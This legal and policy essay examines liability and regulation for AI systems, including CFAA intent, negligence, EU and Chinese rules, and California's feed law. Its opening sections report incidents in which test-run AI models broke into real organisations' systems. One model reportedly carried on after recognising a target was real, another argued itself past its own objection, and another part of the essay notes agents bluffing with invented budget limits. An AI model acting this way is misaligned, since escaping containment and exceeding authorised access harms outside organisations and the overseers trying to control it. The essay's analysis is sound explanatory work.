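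The news prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six runs, Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of real organisations. These runs involved three incidents, each at a different organisation, the earliest in April. Anthropic notified the organisations on July 27. The two it had reached hadn't noticed anything.

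Anthropic had told Claude to find a piece of information hidden on another machine and set no limits on where to look. It had also told Claude that the environment was a simulation with no internet access. This was false because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that supplied the test environment.

Each incident involved a different model, and the models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. In all four of its runs, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that it was inside a real company's system and kept going. Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that if the internet were real, its plan would be a real attack and "NOT okay", but then convinced itself that everything was simulated. An internal research model stopped when it worked out that its target was real. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure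 of the models' values, but admits that Mythos 5's behaviour fell short of ideal.

There is no sign so far of a criminal charge over any of these break-ins, or of a lawsuit by an organisation whose systems the models entered. Hugging Face seems unlikely to sue, because its chief executive praised OpenAI's cooperation in a statement quoted by Axios in *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The closest thing to a legal consequence may be Iowa's October lawsuit against OpenAI, which includes a separate count on how the company tests autonomous agents.

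Governments have mostly responded to the incidents with talk. According to The Next Web's *AI agents are breaking into companies on their own*, President Trump said the White House was "looking at controls", and European officials were discussing them with both companies. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI, 2026) notes that Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute also disclosed serious containment failures of their own within weeks.

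### Why a hacking charge would be hard to prove

The main offences in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act require that a person intentionally accessed a computer without authorization. OpenAI's staff meant the models to attack targets inside a closed test, but nothing published so far suggests that anyone meant the models to enter Hugging Face's systems.

One provision of the act requires only recklessness about the damage, and Cohen and colleagues think a company that deliberately disabled its safeguards could be charged under it. But a prosecutor would still have to prove that the defendant accessed the computer intentionally.

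Cohen and colleagues cite two precedents that seem to support liability for unintended damage, though in both someone had deliberately sent software to other people's machines. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of a man whose self-copying program had spread through university, government and military computers and damaged them without further direction from him. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a court let a claim proceed against a carmaker whose remote software update had caused damage it didn't intend. At OpenAI, the access seems to have been accidental as well as the damage.

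The Ninth Circuit's narrow reading of "access" in the Comet case probably wouldn't protect OpenAI, because no customer was involved when its models reached Hugging Face. A prosecutor would, however, have difficulty proving that OpenAI acted "intentionally".

*Wilful blindness*, a doctrine that treats people as knowing something if they deliberately avoided finding it out, might help to prove intent. *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), by the law firm Alston & Bird, describes how this could work. If a user tells an agent to hack someone, the user's own intent is enough. If the user gives a vague order to a system they know to be a capable hacker, and deliberately avoids learning how it gets results, a court might find wilful blindness. If the agent does something that neither its developer nor its operator could have anticipated, intent is very hard to prove unless they ignored earlier warnings or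 switched off safety controls.

The OpenAI test has features of more than one of these situations. The company asked the models to hack and switched off safeguards, which counts against it. But it also isolated the test, which suggests it cared whether the models reached real computers. Anthropic has a better defence, since neither it nor Irregular knew the machines were online, and it stopped all its hacking tests on the day it first saw signs of a problem.

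The strongest evidence of a guilty mind in either company's account concerns Opus 4.7. If an Anthropic employee had realised that he was inside a stranger's system and carried on, a prosecutor could have charged him, and perhaps Anthropic too, because courts attribute employees' states of mind to corporations. A model isn't an employee or a person, so under current law it has no guilty mind that a court could attribute to Anthropic.

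British prosecutors would have much the same trouble. In *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), the law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that the basic offence in the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires a person to intend unauthorised access. In America, Trump signed an executive order in June directing the attorney general to prioritise hacking cases involving AI. The order may lead to more investigations, but it doesn't change what prosecutors have to prove.

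### Why negligence is easier

A negligence claim would avoid most of these difficulties. Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care and that the failure caused foreseeable harm, but not that anyone intended the break-in. A company that asks powerful models to hack systems can foresee that they might hack the wrong one, and OpenAI evidently did foresee this, since it isolated the test. The argument would be about whether the isolation was good enough.

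Anthropic's own statements strongly support the claim against it. The company lists measures that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely, such as checking every route to the internet beforehand, watching the tests in real time and telling Claude which systems were off limits.

If an automatic check had cost $1 per run, checking all 141,006 runs would have cost about $141,000, or $47,000 for each of the three organisations. If the checks would have stopped the break-ins, and the organisations lost more than $47,000 each on average, then skipping the checks was careless under Learned Hand's test. Finding out in advance whether the machines were online would presumably have cost far less.

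Courts often apply the economic loss rule to negligence claims too, so a victim would want to show damage to its systems or data. A civil claim under the hacking statute could cover the cost of an investigation, but the victim would have to prove intentional access, as a prosecutor would.

OpenAI could also argue that no one had seen models do anything like this before. But Mishcon de Reya expects the next company in this position to find it harder to claim it couldn't have foreseen the consequences.

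### Judging the company by what was reasonable

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) propose a test of reasonable care for cases where a law requires a human being to have acted with purpose, knowledge or recklessness. The test would apply to the people who designed, maintained and used the AI program. Where the law already sets a stricter standard, such as strict liability or a trustee's duty to a client, the same standard would apply to AI. Courts could also presume, where necessary, that a program intends the foreseeable consequences of its actions, but a human being or a company would always bear the liability.

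Ayres and Balkin justify this by looking at why courts consider a defendant's actual thoughts at all. *Counterman* and the actual malice rule protect people who might otherwise be too frightened to speak. A program has no liberty to protect and doesn't fear lawsuits, so they see no reason to extend those rules to it.

Like Nina Brown, they would treat defamation by a language model as a product problem. The model's designers would have to train and test it carefully, filter out invented accusations, and keep updating the system. A warning wouldn't excuse a bad design. Walters would still have lost under this approach, because he had neither damages nor evidence of what OpenAI should have done. Starbuck would be much better off, because he could argue that Google responded badly to his complaints. He wouldn't have to find an individual who meant him harm, and nobody would need to decide whether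 a chatbot's output can count as a confession.

The weak point is the argument about fear. Even though the program doesn't fear lawsuits, the company does, and as in *Smith v. California*, the public could lose true information along with the false. Ayres and Balkin reply that the level of protection is generally the same whether a court focuses on speakers or listeners, and that courts don't excuse a malicious libel just because readers wanted to see it. Their reply is true, but it doesn't explain why a court should remove the actual malice rule, which protects readers' access to accurate reporting and the honest mistakes that come with it.

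Ayres and Balkin's approach works well in a civil case over the break-ins. A court would ask whether OpenAI's isolation and Anthropic's checks were reasonable, and Anthropic could hardly defend itself by pointing out that Claude thought the internet was fake. The approach works badly in a criminal case. Read literally, it would turn a crime of intentional hacking into a crime of careless testing, and an engineer could go to prison for misconfiguring a machine. Ayres and Balkin mention criminal law as one of the fields where the lack of intent causes problems, but they analyze only defamation and copyright in detail.

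A 2023 Senate bill on AI and securities violations proposed a compromise. It would have removed the need to prove intent but excused anyone who took reasonable steps to prevent the violation. A similar rule for intrusions would fit the facts here, because OpenAI and Anthropic know what precautions they took, while Hugging Face has to guess.

### Treating the system's conduct as intentional

In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay take almost the opposite approach, arguing that legal intent has never depended on what a person was actually thinking. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a contract case, a man claimed that he had agreed to sell his farm only as a joke. He lost because his words and conduct reasonably conveyed that he was serious. Courts also convict corporations, which have no minds. So a court could treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose and attribute that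 conduct to the company behind the system.

Gervais and Nay propose that a court consider five factors: how independently the system acted, whether it kept pursuing its goal despite obstacles, whether its design led people to rely on it, how hard its behaviour is to explain, and how risky its setting was. They tested the second factor by asking an AI agent to build a working server while they caused one failure after another. In 50 trials it sometimes gave up, but it never switched to an easier goal. In 100 simulated negotiations, agents bluffed by inventing budget limits that nobody had given them. The results are suggestive but narrow. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, designed and ran the experiments with little human direction.

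In the Hugging Face intrusion, most of the factors favour a finding of intent. The models acted without step-by-step direction and kept going for days, and the setting was among the riskiest in software testing. Only reliance is missing, since nobody at Hugging Face had trusted the models. A court could then treat the break-in as an intentional wrong committed in the course of work that OpenAI had assigned, and hold OpenAI liable as an employer is for an employee's wrongs. Unlike under Ayres and Balkin's approach, OpenAI would have to pay even if it had isolated the models very well.

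The factors are less helpful when people can describe the goal in several ways. If the models' task was to get a high score, they pursued it persistently. But if it was to exploit the vulnerabilities in the test, they abandoned it when they went looking for the answers, which makes the break-in look like a departure from the assigned work, for which an employer might not be liable.

Anthropic's incidents are harder to judge because Claude clearly meant to get into the systems it entered, but for most of the time it believed they were part of an exercise. A human tester with the same belief would have a good defence if charged with intentional unauthorised access. None of the five factors covers a mistaken belief about permission. If courts accept this mistake as a defence, the result could depend on a few lines of a model's reasoning, and Opus 4.7 would have "intended" a break-in that Mythos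 5 did not. A company could also reduce its liability by telling its models that everything they see is a simulation. If courts ignore the mistake, they are no longer really asking about intent, and it would be simpler to ask whether Anthropic was careless.

Gervais and Nay wouldn't use ascribed intent to convict an AI system of a crime, because punishment presupposes someone who can deserve blame. In criminal cases, they would instead ask whether the people who decided to run the system knowingly took an unjustifiable risk. They disagree with people who want the law to punish or deter AI agents directly, though not necessarily with O'Keefe and colleagues, whose law-following AI would have duties that courts enforce against humans.

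### A new offence of reckless or negligent release

Existing hacking statutes don't punish that decision, so a legislature would have to create an offence. Mishcon de Reya raises the possibility that Britain could make it a crime to recklessly or negligently release a system that can cause real harm through hacking. Gervais and Nay suggest something similar, modelled on *endangerment* offences, which punish people for creating a serious risk even if nobody gets hurt. Under such an offence, the prosecutor would not need to prove that anyone intended to enter Hugging Face's computers.

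The law would need careful drafting, starting with the word "release". An offence limited to products on the market would not have covered any of these incidents, because OpenAI's prototype was for internal use only and every model involved was being tested.

A recklessness standard might not lead to a conviction in either case. A prosecutor would have to show that particular people at OpenAI realised there was a substantial risk of escape and ran the test anyway. They knew what the models could do, but they may have believed that the isolation would hold. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record every decision to reduce safeguards, and the risk assessment behind it, as a defence against recklessness charges. A prosecutor could just as easily use such a record to convict a company whose engineers had written down the risk and gone ahead. Nobody at Anthropic knew that the machines were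 online, so recklessness would be very difficult to prove there.

A negligence standard would make a conviction much easier, probably too easy. Companies run these tests to learn what a model can do before the public gets it, and the threat of prosecution for honest mistakes might lead them to test less. It might also discourage them from reviewing old runs, and their lawyers might well advise against doing so. Anthropic discovered its break-ins only because it reviewed old runs, and the organisations it reached had noticed nothing.

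Recklessness seems a better standard than negligence for a crime, with negligence left to civil courts, where the worst outcome is having to pay large damages. Recklessness would also become easier to prove over time. In early July 2026 an engineer could sincerely believe that a model under test would stay in its test environment, but a company that runs the same test with the same precautions now will struggle to convince a jury that it never considered the risk.

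## What regulators can require before harm occurs

A prosecutor could use an offence of reckless release only after a company had taken the risk, and most lawsuits start after somebody gets hurt. Regulators can act earlier by telling companies what to do before they release an AI system or while people are using it.

What regulators require depends on how they see the system. If they see a chatbot as a medium, they worry about what people will read, and the natural tools are labels, procedures for reporting and removing bad content, bans on certain answers, and age limits. If they see an AI agent as an actor, they worry about what it will do without supervision. They then want tests before release, sealed test environments, limits on what the agent can spend or access, logs of its actions, a way to identify it, and the power to suspend it. Testing also fits the view of AI as a product, since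 manufacturers test ordinary products too.

### Labels, removals and age limits

The European Union has a law of each kind, and ChatGPT now falls under both. The Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online services that carry or find other people's content. A website that hosts users' posts, for example, must let people report illegal posts and promptly decide what to do about them. Services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have heavier duties, according to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (2026).

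On August 31, 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a "very large online search engine". It was the first chatbot on the list, as Hajdari (2026) reports in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*. From January 2027, OpenAI will have to assess and reduce the risks its service poses to elections, public health, children and mental well-being. It must also undergo independent audits, give approved researchers access to data, and publish an archive of the adverts it shows.

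Stan (2026) points out in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* that the platform label would have come with a safe harbour, the European protection for companies that host other people's content. OpenAI could then have argued that somebody else supplied ChatGPT's words. Google made a similar argument in Munich, without success.

Labeling ChatGPT a search engine also leaves a gap, because it often answers without searching the web. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) put its search users in the EU at 159.1 million, which is only part of its audience there. They think OpenAI may have to assess the chat function as a "related system", but the Commission hasn't settled the point. The DSA therefore clearly regulates ChatGPT when a teenager asks it to find a news article, but may not when he confides in it.

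The EU's AI Act partly fills this gap with labelling rules that don't depend on search. Since August 2, 2026, chatbots have had to tell users they are dealing with AI, and AI-generated content has had to carry marks that software can detect, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Anyone who publishes a deepfake must label it.

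China goes much further in holding companies responsible for what their chatbots say. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, give companies that offer chatbots to the public the same responsibilities as producers of online content. The chatbot's output must uphold "core socialist values". A company that discovers illegal output must stop it, correct the model and report it to the authorities. If the service could influence public opinion, the company must also carry out a security assessment.

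A Chinese technical standard from 2024 shows how such an assessment works. The company prepares at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those it gets in the test. The company also prepares at least 500 questions that the model should answer, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of them, so a chatbot that refuses everything would fail. The examiners test the model in advance, but they are checking what it says. The measures don't make a company liable for every mistake, as Liang found when he sued over the nonexistent campus.

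American states have concentrated on *companion chatbots*, which people use for friendship or emotional support. A California law in force since January 2026 requires the operator to disclose that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable user could be misled, and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If the operator knows a user is a minor, the chatbot must remind the user to take a break at least every three hours. New York requires similar reminders to users of any age that the chatbot isn't human.

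Barthold's objection to Florida's proposed hourly reminder applies to these laws too, since they also require a chatbot to convey a message the state wrote. A reminder every three hours is less of a nuisance than an hourly one, which would help the laws if a court weighed the burden but wouldn't change which test the court applied.

### Tests, limits and the power to stop a system

The AI Act has no separate category for AI agents. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an agent will typically count as an AI system that contains a general-purpose model, so the rules for both apply. The model's autonomy and ability to use tools can determine whether it is classified as posing "systemic risk". Developers of such models must assess and reduce large-scale dangers, including cyberattacks and loss of human control.

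The Commission's AI Office can now enforce these duties. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can demand documents, obtain access to a model, order a company to fix a problem, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

More detailed rules for "high-risk" systems will follow in December 2027 and August 2028, including requirements for automatic logs and human oversight. These are sensible requirements for an AI agent that can act unattended, but under the Act, whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its purpose. The rules will therefore cover an agent that screens job applicants but probably not the kettle shop's purchasing agent, even if it controls the shop's bank account.

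*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that tool use and multi-step planning increase risks that the AI Act already addresses in principle, but that applying the Act to those risks requires dedicated analysis. The European Commission calls its thinking on agents preliminary.

On January 22, 2026, Singapore published a voluntary framework specifically for AI agents. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026) describes it as apparently the only formal framework of its kind. It sensibly advises businesses to limit which tools and data an agent can reach, give the agent a traceable identity, and choose the points at which a person must approve its actions.

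California's frontier-model law of 2025 comes closer to treating AI as an actor than anything in the state's chatbot law. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model, and report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days.

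The statute's definition of catastrophic risk includes an AI system acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The risk qualifies only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The definition uses criminal law to describe the system's conduct, but it does not make the system criminally liable.

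That threshold may be too high for an early warning system. Most incidents that developers must report involve death, injury or a catastrophe that has already happened. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so OpenAI might have had no duty to report it under the 2025 text. A duty to report escapes that cause no damage would be more useful, because such escapes show regulators what could go wrong next time.

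Proposals in Congress would add the power to stop a release. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for regular risk reports, reviews by outside evaluators, and better protection against model theft. Quartz (2026) reports that the company also wants the government to be able to block or delay models that pose catastrophic risks. The proposal covers biological weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control, and AI that speeds up AI development.

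The same month, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a bipartisan draft that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). According to LawAI, Trahan says the announcement of Anthropic's Mythos model motivated her to support the bill. A later Senate draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and displace state laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). None of these proposals appears to have become law.

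The fight over state laws is therefore partly about whether the law will treat AI as a medium of speech or as an actor. If Congress replaced all state AI laws with a statute on catastrophic risk, it could eliminate the reminders and suicide-prevention procedures required for companion chatbots without any substitute.

### What the feed ruling adds

In the United States, any of these rules may face a free-speech challenge. If a state forbade AI systems to recommend imported kettles, it would be suppressing a message, and a court would probably apply strict scrutiny. If the state instead required human approval before AI systems paid refunds above the purchase price, the kettle shop's assistant could still say anything about kettles and refunds. That rule's purpose has nothing to do with ideas, so the state would probably need only a rational reason for it.

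California's Senate Bill 976, which regulates social-media feeds, lies between these examples. It bars platforms from showing minors an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. The definition covers feeds that select posts using information about the user, such as the videos he watched last week, but exempts posts he searches for or expressly requests. Platforms must also let parents limit the time their child spends on such a feed, with a default of one hour a day.

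Meta, TikTok and Google argued that their feeds are their own expression. Judge Edward Davila of the US District Court for the Northern District of California disagreed in his *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* of August 5, 2026. Meta's software, for example, estimates the probability that a user will like a post, comment on it or watch it to the end, and combines these estimates into a score. The companies said the resulting feed conveys a message along the lines of "we think you will find this interesting", but Davila called it "a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests."

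Davila contrasted this with content moderation. When a platform bans hate speech, it acts on its staff's judgment that hate speech is bad, and the First Amendment protects that judgment. When software fills a boy's feed with cat videos, nobody at the company has taken a position on cats. The companies replied that their engineers had made many choices, including to maximise engagement, but Davila didn't think human involvement could make an unexpressive result expressive. Barthold proposed that a human choice anywhere in the process should be enough for protection, which would have led to the opposite outcome.

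The listener argument also failed, because minors could still search for any video on the platform. Calvert (2026), in *A California Showdown Over Platforms' Expressive Rights*, objects that the ruling hurts minors' ability to find lawful content efficiently. The objection is reasonable, since YouTube users upload hundreds of hours of video every minute and people can't search for videos they don't know exist. But it concerns inconvenience, so it is weaker than Corliss Lamont's claim to a magazine the Post Office was holding back.

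The courts have not treated the statute's several other rules alike. The results below come from Davila's order and a 2025 appeal. EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rejects NetChoice's Attack on California's Addictive Feed Regulation* and JURIST's *US federal court upholds California social media youth protection law* describe the appeal.

| Rule in SB 976 | What the courts did |
|---|---|
| Platforms need a parent's consent to show a minor a personalised feed | Let the state enforce it, because the companies hadn't shown that their feeds were expressive |
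| Minors' accounts are private by default | Let the state enforce it under intermediate scrutiny |
| Parents can hide the number of likes on posts | Blocked it under strict scrutiny, because it singled out certain content |
| Platforms may not notify minors during certain hours by default | Blocked it in 2024 |
| Platforms must publish figures about their young users each year | Blocked it in 2024 |

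The first three results fit the idea that rules about how a system works fare better in court than rules about what it shows. The notification rule fits less well, because it failed even though it governed when a message arrived, not what it said. Calling a rule a regulation of conduct doesn't guarantee that it will survive. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law on the use of doctors' prescription data because it was aimed at drug companies' marketing.

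Davila's ruling is also provisional. He refused to suspend enforcement during the companies' appeal, according to MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026), and the appeal was still pending in October, when California filed a brief described in MediaPost's *California To Court* (2026). A higher court could easily decide that a feed's recommendations are expressive, like a bookseller's. The feed rule might survive even then, because it applies whatever the posts are about, so a court could use intermediate scrutiny.

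For chatbots, the ruling best supports restrictions similar to the feed rule, such as a ban on using a child's past conversations to work out what will keep him talking. It gives much less support to a ban on discussing religion with him. He couldn't avoid that ban by using a search box, because the chatbot would refuse to answer. A developer's written guidelines also look like the community standards that Davila considered protected, so the ruling wouldn't let a state rewrite Grok's system prompt.

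Davila's reasoning may also hurt platforms in other lawsuits. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* describes an assumption that content with less Section 230 protection should get more First Amendment protection, because it is the platform's own expression. Davila's reasoning casts doubt on that assumption. If a feature is neither other people's information nor the company's expression, the company could lose both defences.

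### When a test or a report is compelled speech

Companies can object that rules treating AI as an actor also burden speech. A law that requires developers to publish their risk assessments, for example, makes them say things they would rather not say.

The objection has succeeded in court. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked a California requirement that online businesses report on whether their services could expose children to harmful content and plan how to reduce the risk. The reports were for the state rather than the public, but the court thought California was making private companies judge content on its behalf. The same year, the court blocked a law that made social-media companies report how they defined hate speech and disinformation, because it forced them to give opinions on contested subjects. In March 2026 it lifted most but not all of a later injunction against the children's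 law, according to Reuters' *US appeals court voids most of injunction* (2026).

Most frontier-safety reports differ from these. "The model broke out of its test environment in three of 200 runs" is a fact about a product, and a company can report it without taking a position on anything controversial, much like a carmaker that has to publish crash-test results. Courts can still block a requirement to disclose facts, as Davila did with the user figures that California wanted under SB 976.

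A law is more likely to be upheld if it requires developers to disclose results that bear directly on a physical or financial danger. California's frontier law is weaker where it makes developers describe how they think about catastrophic risk, a subject on which experts strongly disagree. But each developer writes its own plan, so the state isn't dictating a view.

A required test can also be a content rule. China's 500 questions and an American test of whether an AI agent can guess passwords both give a model a task and count the results, but the Chinese test fails a model for expressing forbidden ideas, while the American one would fail it for getting into an account. If a state required every model to pass a test of political neutrality, the test should be treated as a content rule even if the state called it a safety test. xAI made a similar complaint about Colorado's original AI law,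 which it said would impose the state's view of fairness.

Helping with biological weapons is harder to classify than hacking, because a model can help a terrorist simply by explaining something, and a rule that limits such help limits what a chatbot may say. California's law avoids part of this problem by excluding risks from information that is already publicly available in a similar form. The state then regulates mainly what the model adds, which is more dangerous and easier to justify restricting.

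A power to block a release raises the problem of prior restraint. If a chatbot's output is speech, a company that needs an official's permission to launch one resembles a cinema that needs a licence to show a film. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a film-licensing system because it put the burden of challenging the censor on the exhibitor and didn't guarantee a quick decision by a judge. To avoid these defects, Congress could give officials a short deadline, make them prove the danger, and provide for prompt review in court. It should also tie the power to measured abilities, such as breaking into computers, so that no president could use it against a chatbot for criticizing him.

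Rules that make agents identify themselves are easier to defend. An online shop could require a shopping agent to send a line of text naming itself and the company that runs it. A law enforcing this requirement would literally compel speech, but only the shop's software would need to read the line. McIntyre's right to hand out unsigned leaflets has little bearing on shopping. The law would be harder to defend if it covered agents that post political opinions, particularly if it made them name the individual user.

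### Agents that publish nothing and chatbots that only talk

Content rules do little to regulate an AI agent that never addresses the public. The AI Act's notice rule doesn't apply to an agent that communicates only with other machines, as the Agentic AI Foundation's *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents* points out. The exception makes sense, since notifying a supplier's ordering software that it is dealing with AI would serve no purpose. But a purchasing agent can therefore spend all the money in the kettle shop's account without triggering the rule.

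Other content rules also miss harmful actions by AI systems. California's companion-chatbot law excludes bots that a business uses only for customer service, and a filter for banned words would not block "refund order 4417, $300". Labels and age checks would not have kept OpenAI's models out of Hugging Face, but a working sealed test environment would have, and an alarm connected to the activity log might have ended the break-in early.

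Conduct rules, such as spending limits, lists of permitted tools and logs of tool calls, don't prevent harm that comes from what an AI says. The Character.AI characters that Sewell Setzer talked to couldn't spend money, run code or open anyone's email, and may have had no tools at all, so they could have complied with all of these rules. The signed records and off switch in Delaware's draft for AI-run companies wouldn't have protected him either, unless someone had been reading the conversations and had known when to use the switch.

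Thresholds for catastrophe also miss harm that is spread across many incidents. If a chatbot with 100 million users contributed to one suicide per million users, 100 people would die in separate incidents. California's frontier AI law counts deaths from a single incident, so it would not treat the chatbot as a catastrophic risk.

The AI Act bans AI that uses manipulative techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban can apply to a chatbot that only talks as well as to an agent that talks someone into approving a payment. Manipulation is hard to tell from persuasion, since a good argument also changes what people do. European judges can weigh the harm against the interference with free expression, whereas an American judge would probably start from the principle that the state may not ban speech for being persuasive.

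American legislatures have more room to regulate the features that make a chatbot hard to leave than to regulate what it says. They could require an age check, limit the length of a child's sessions, or stop a company from training its model to maximise the time children spend with it. None of these rules would dictate what the chatbot says. A rule against a character begging a child not to log off is harder to write, because the begging is both speech and a way of keeping the child there. The state would do better to ban companies from rewarding a model for longer conversations with children than to list forbidden phrases.
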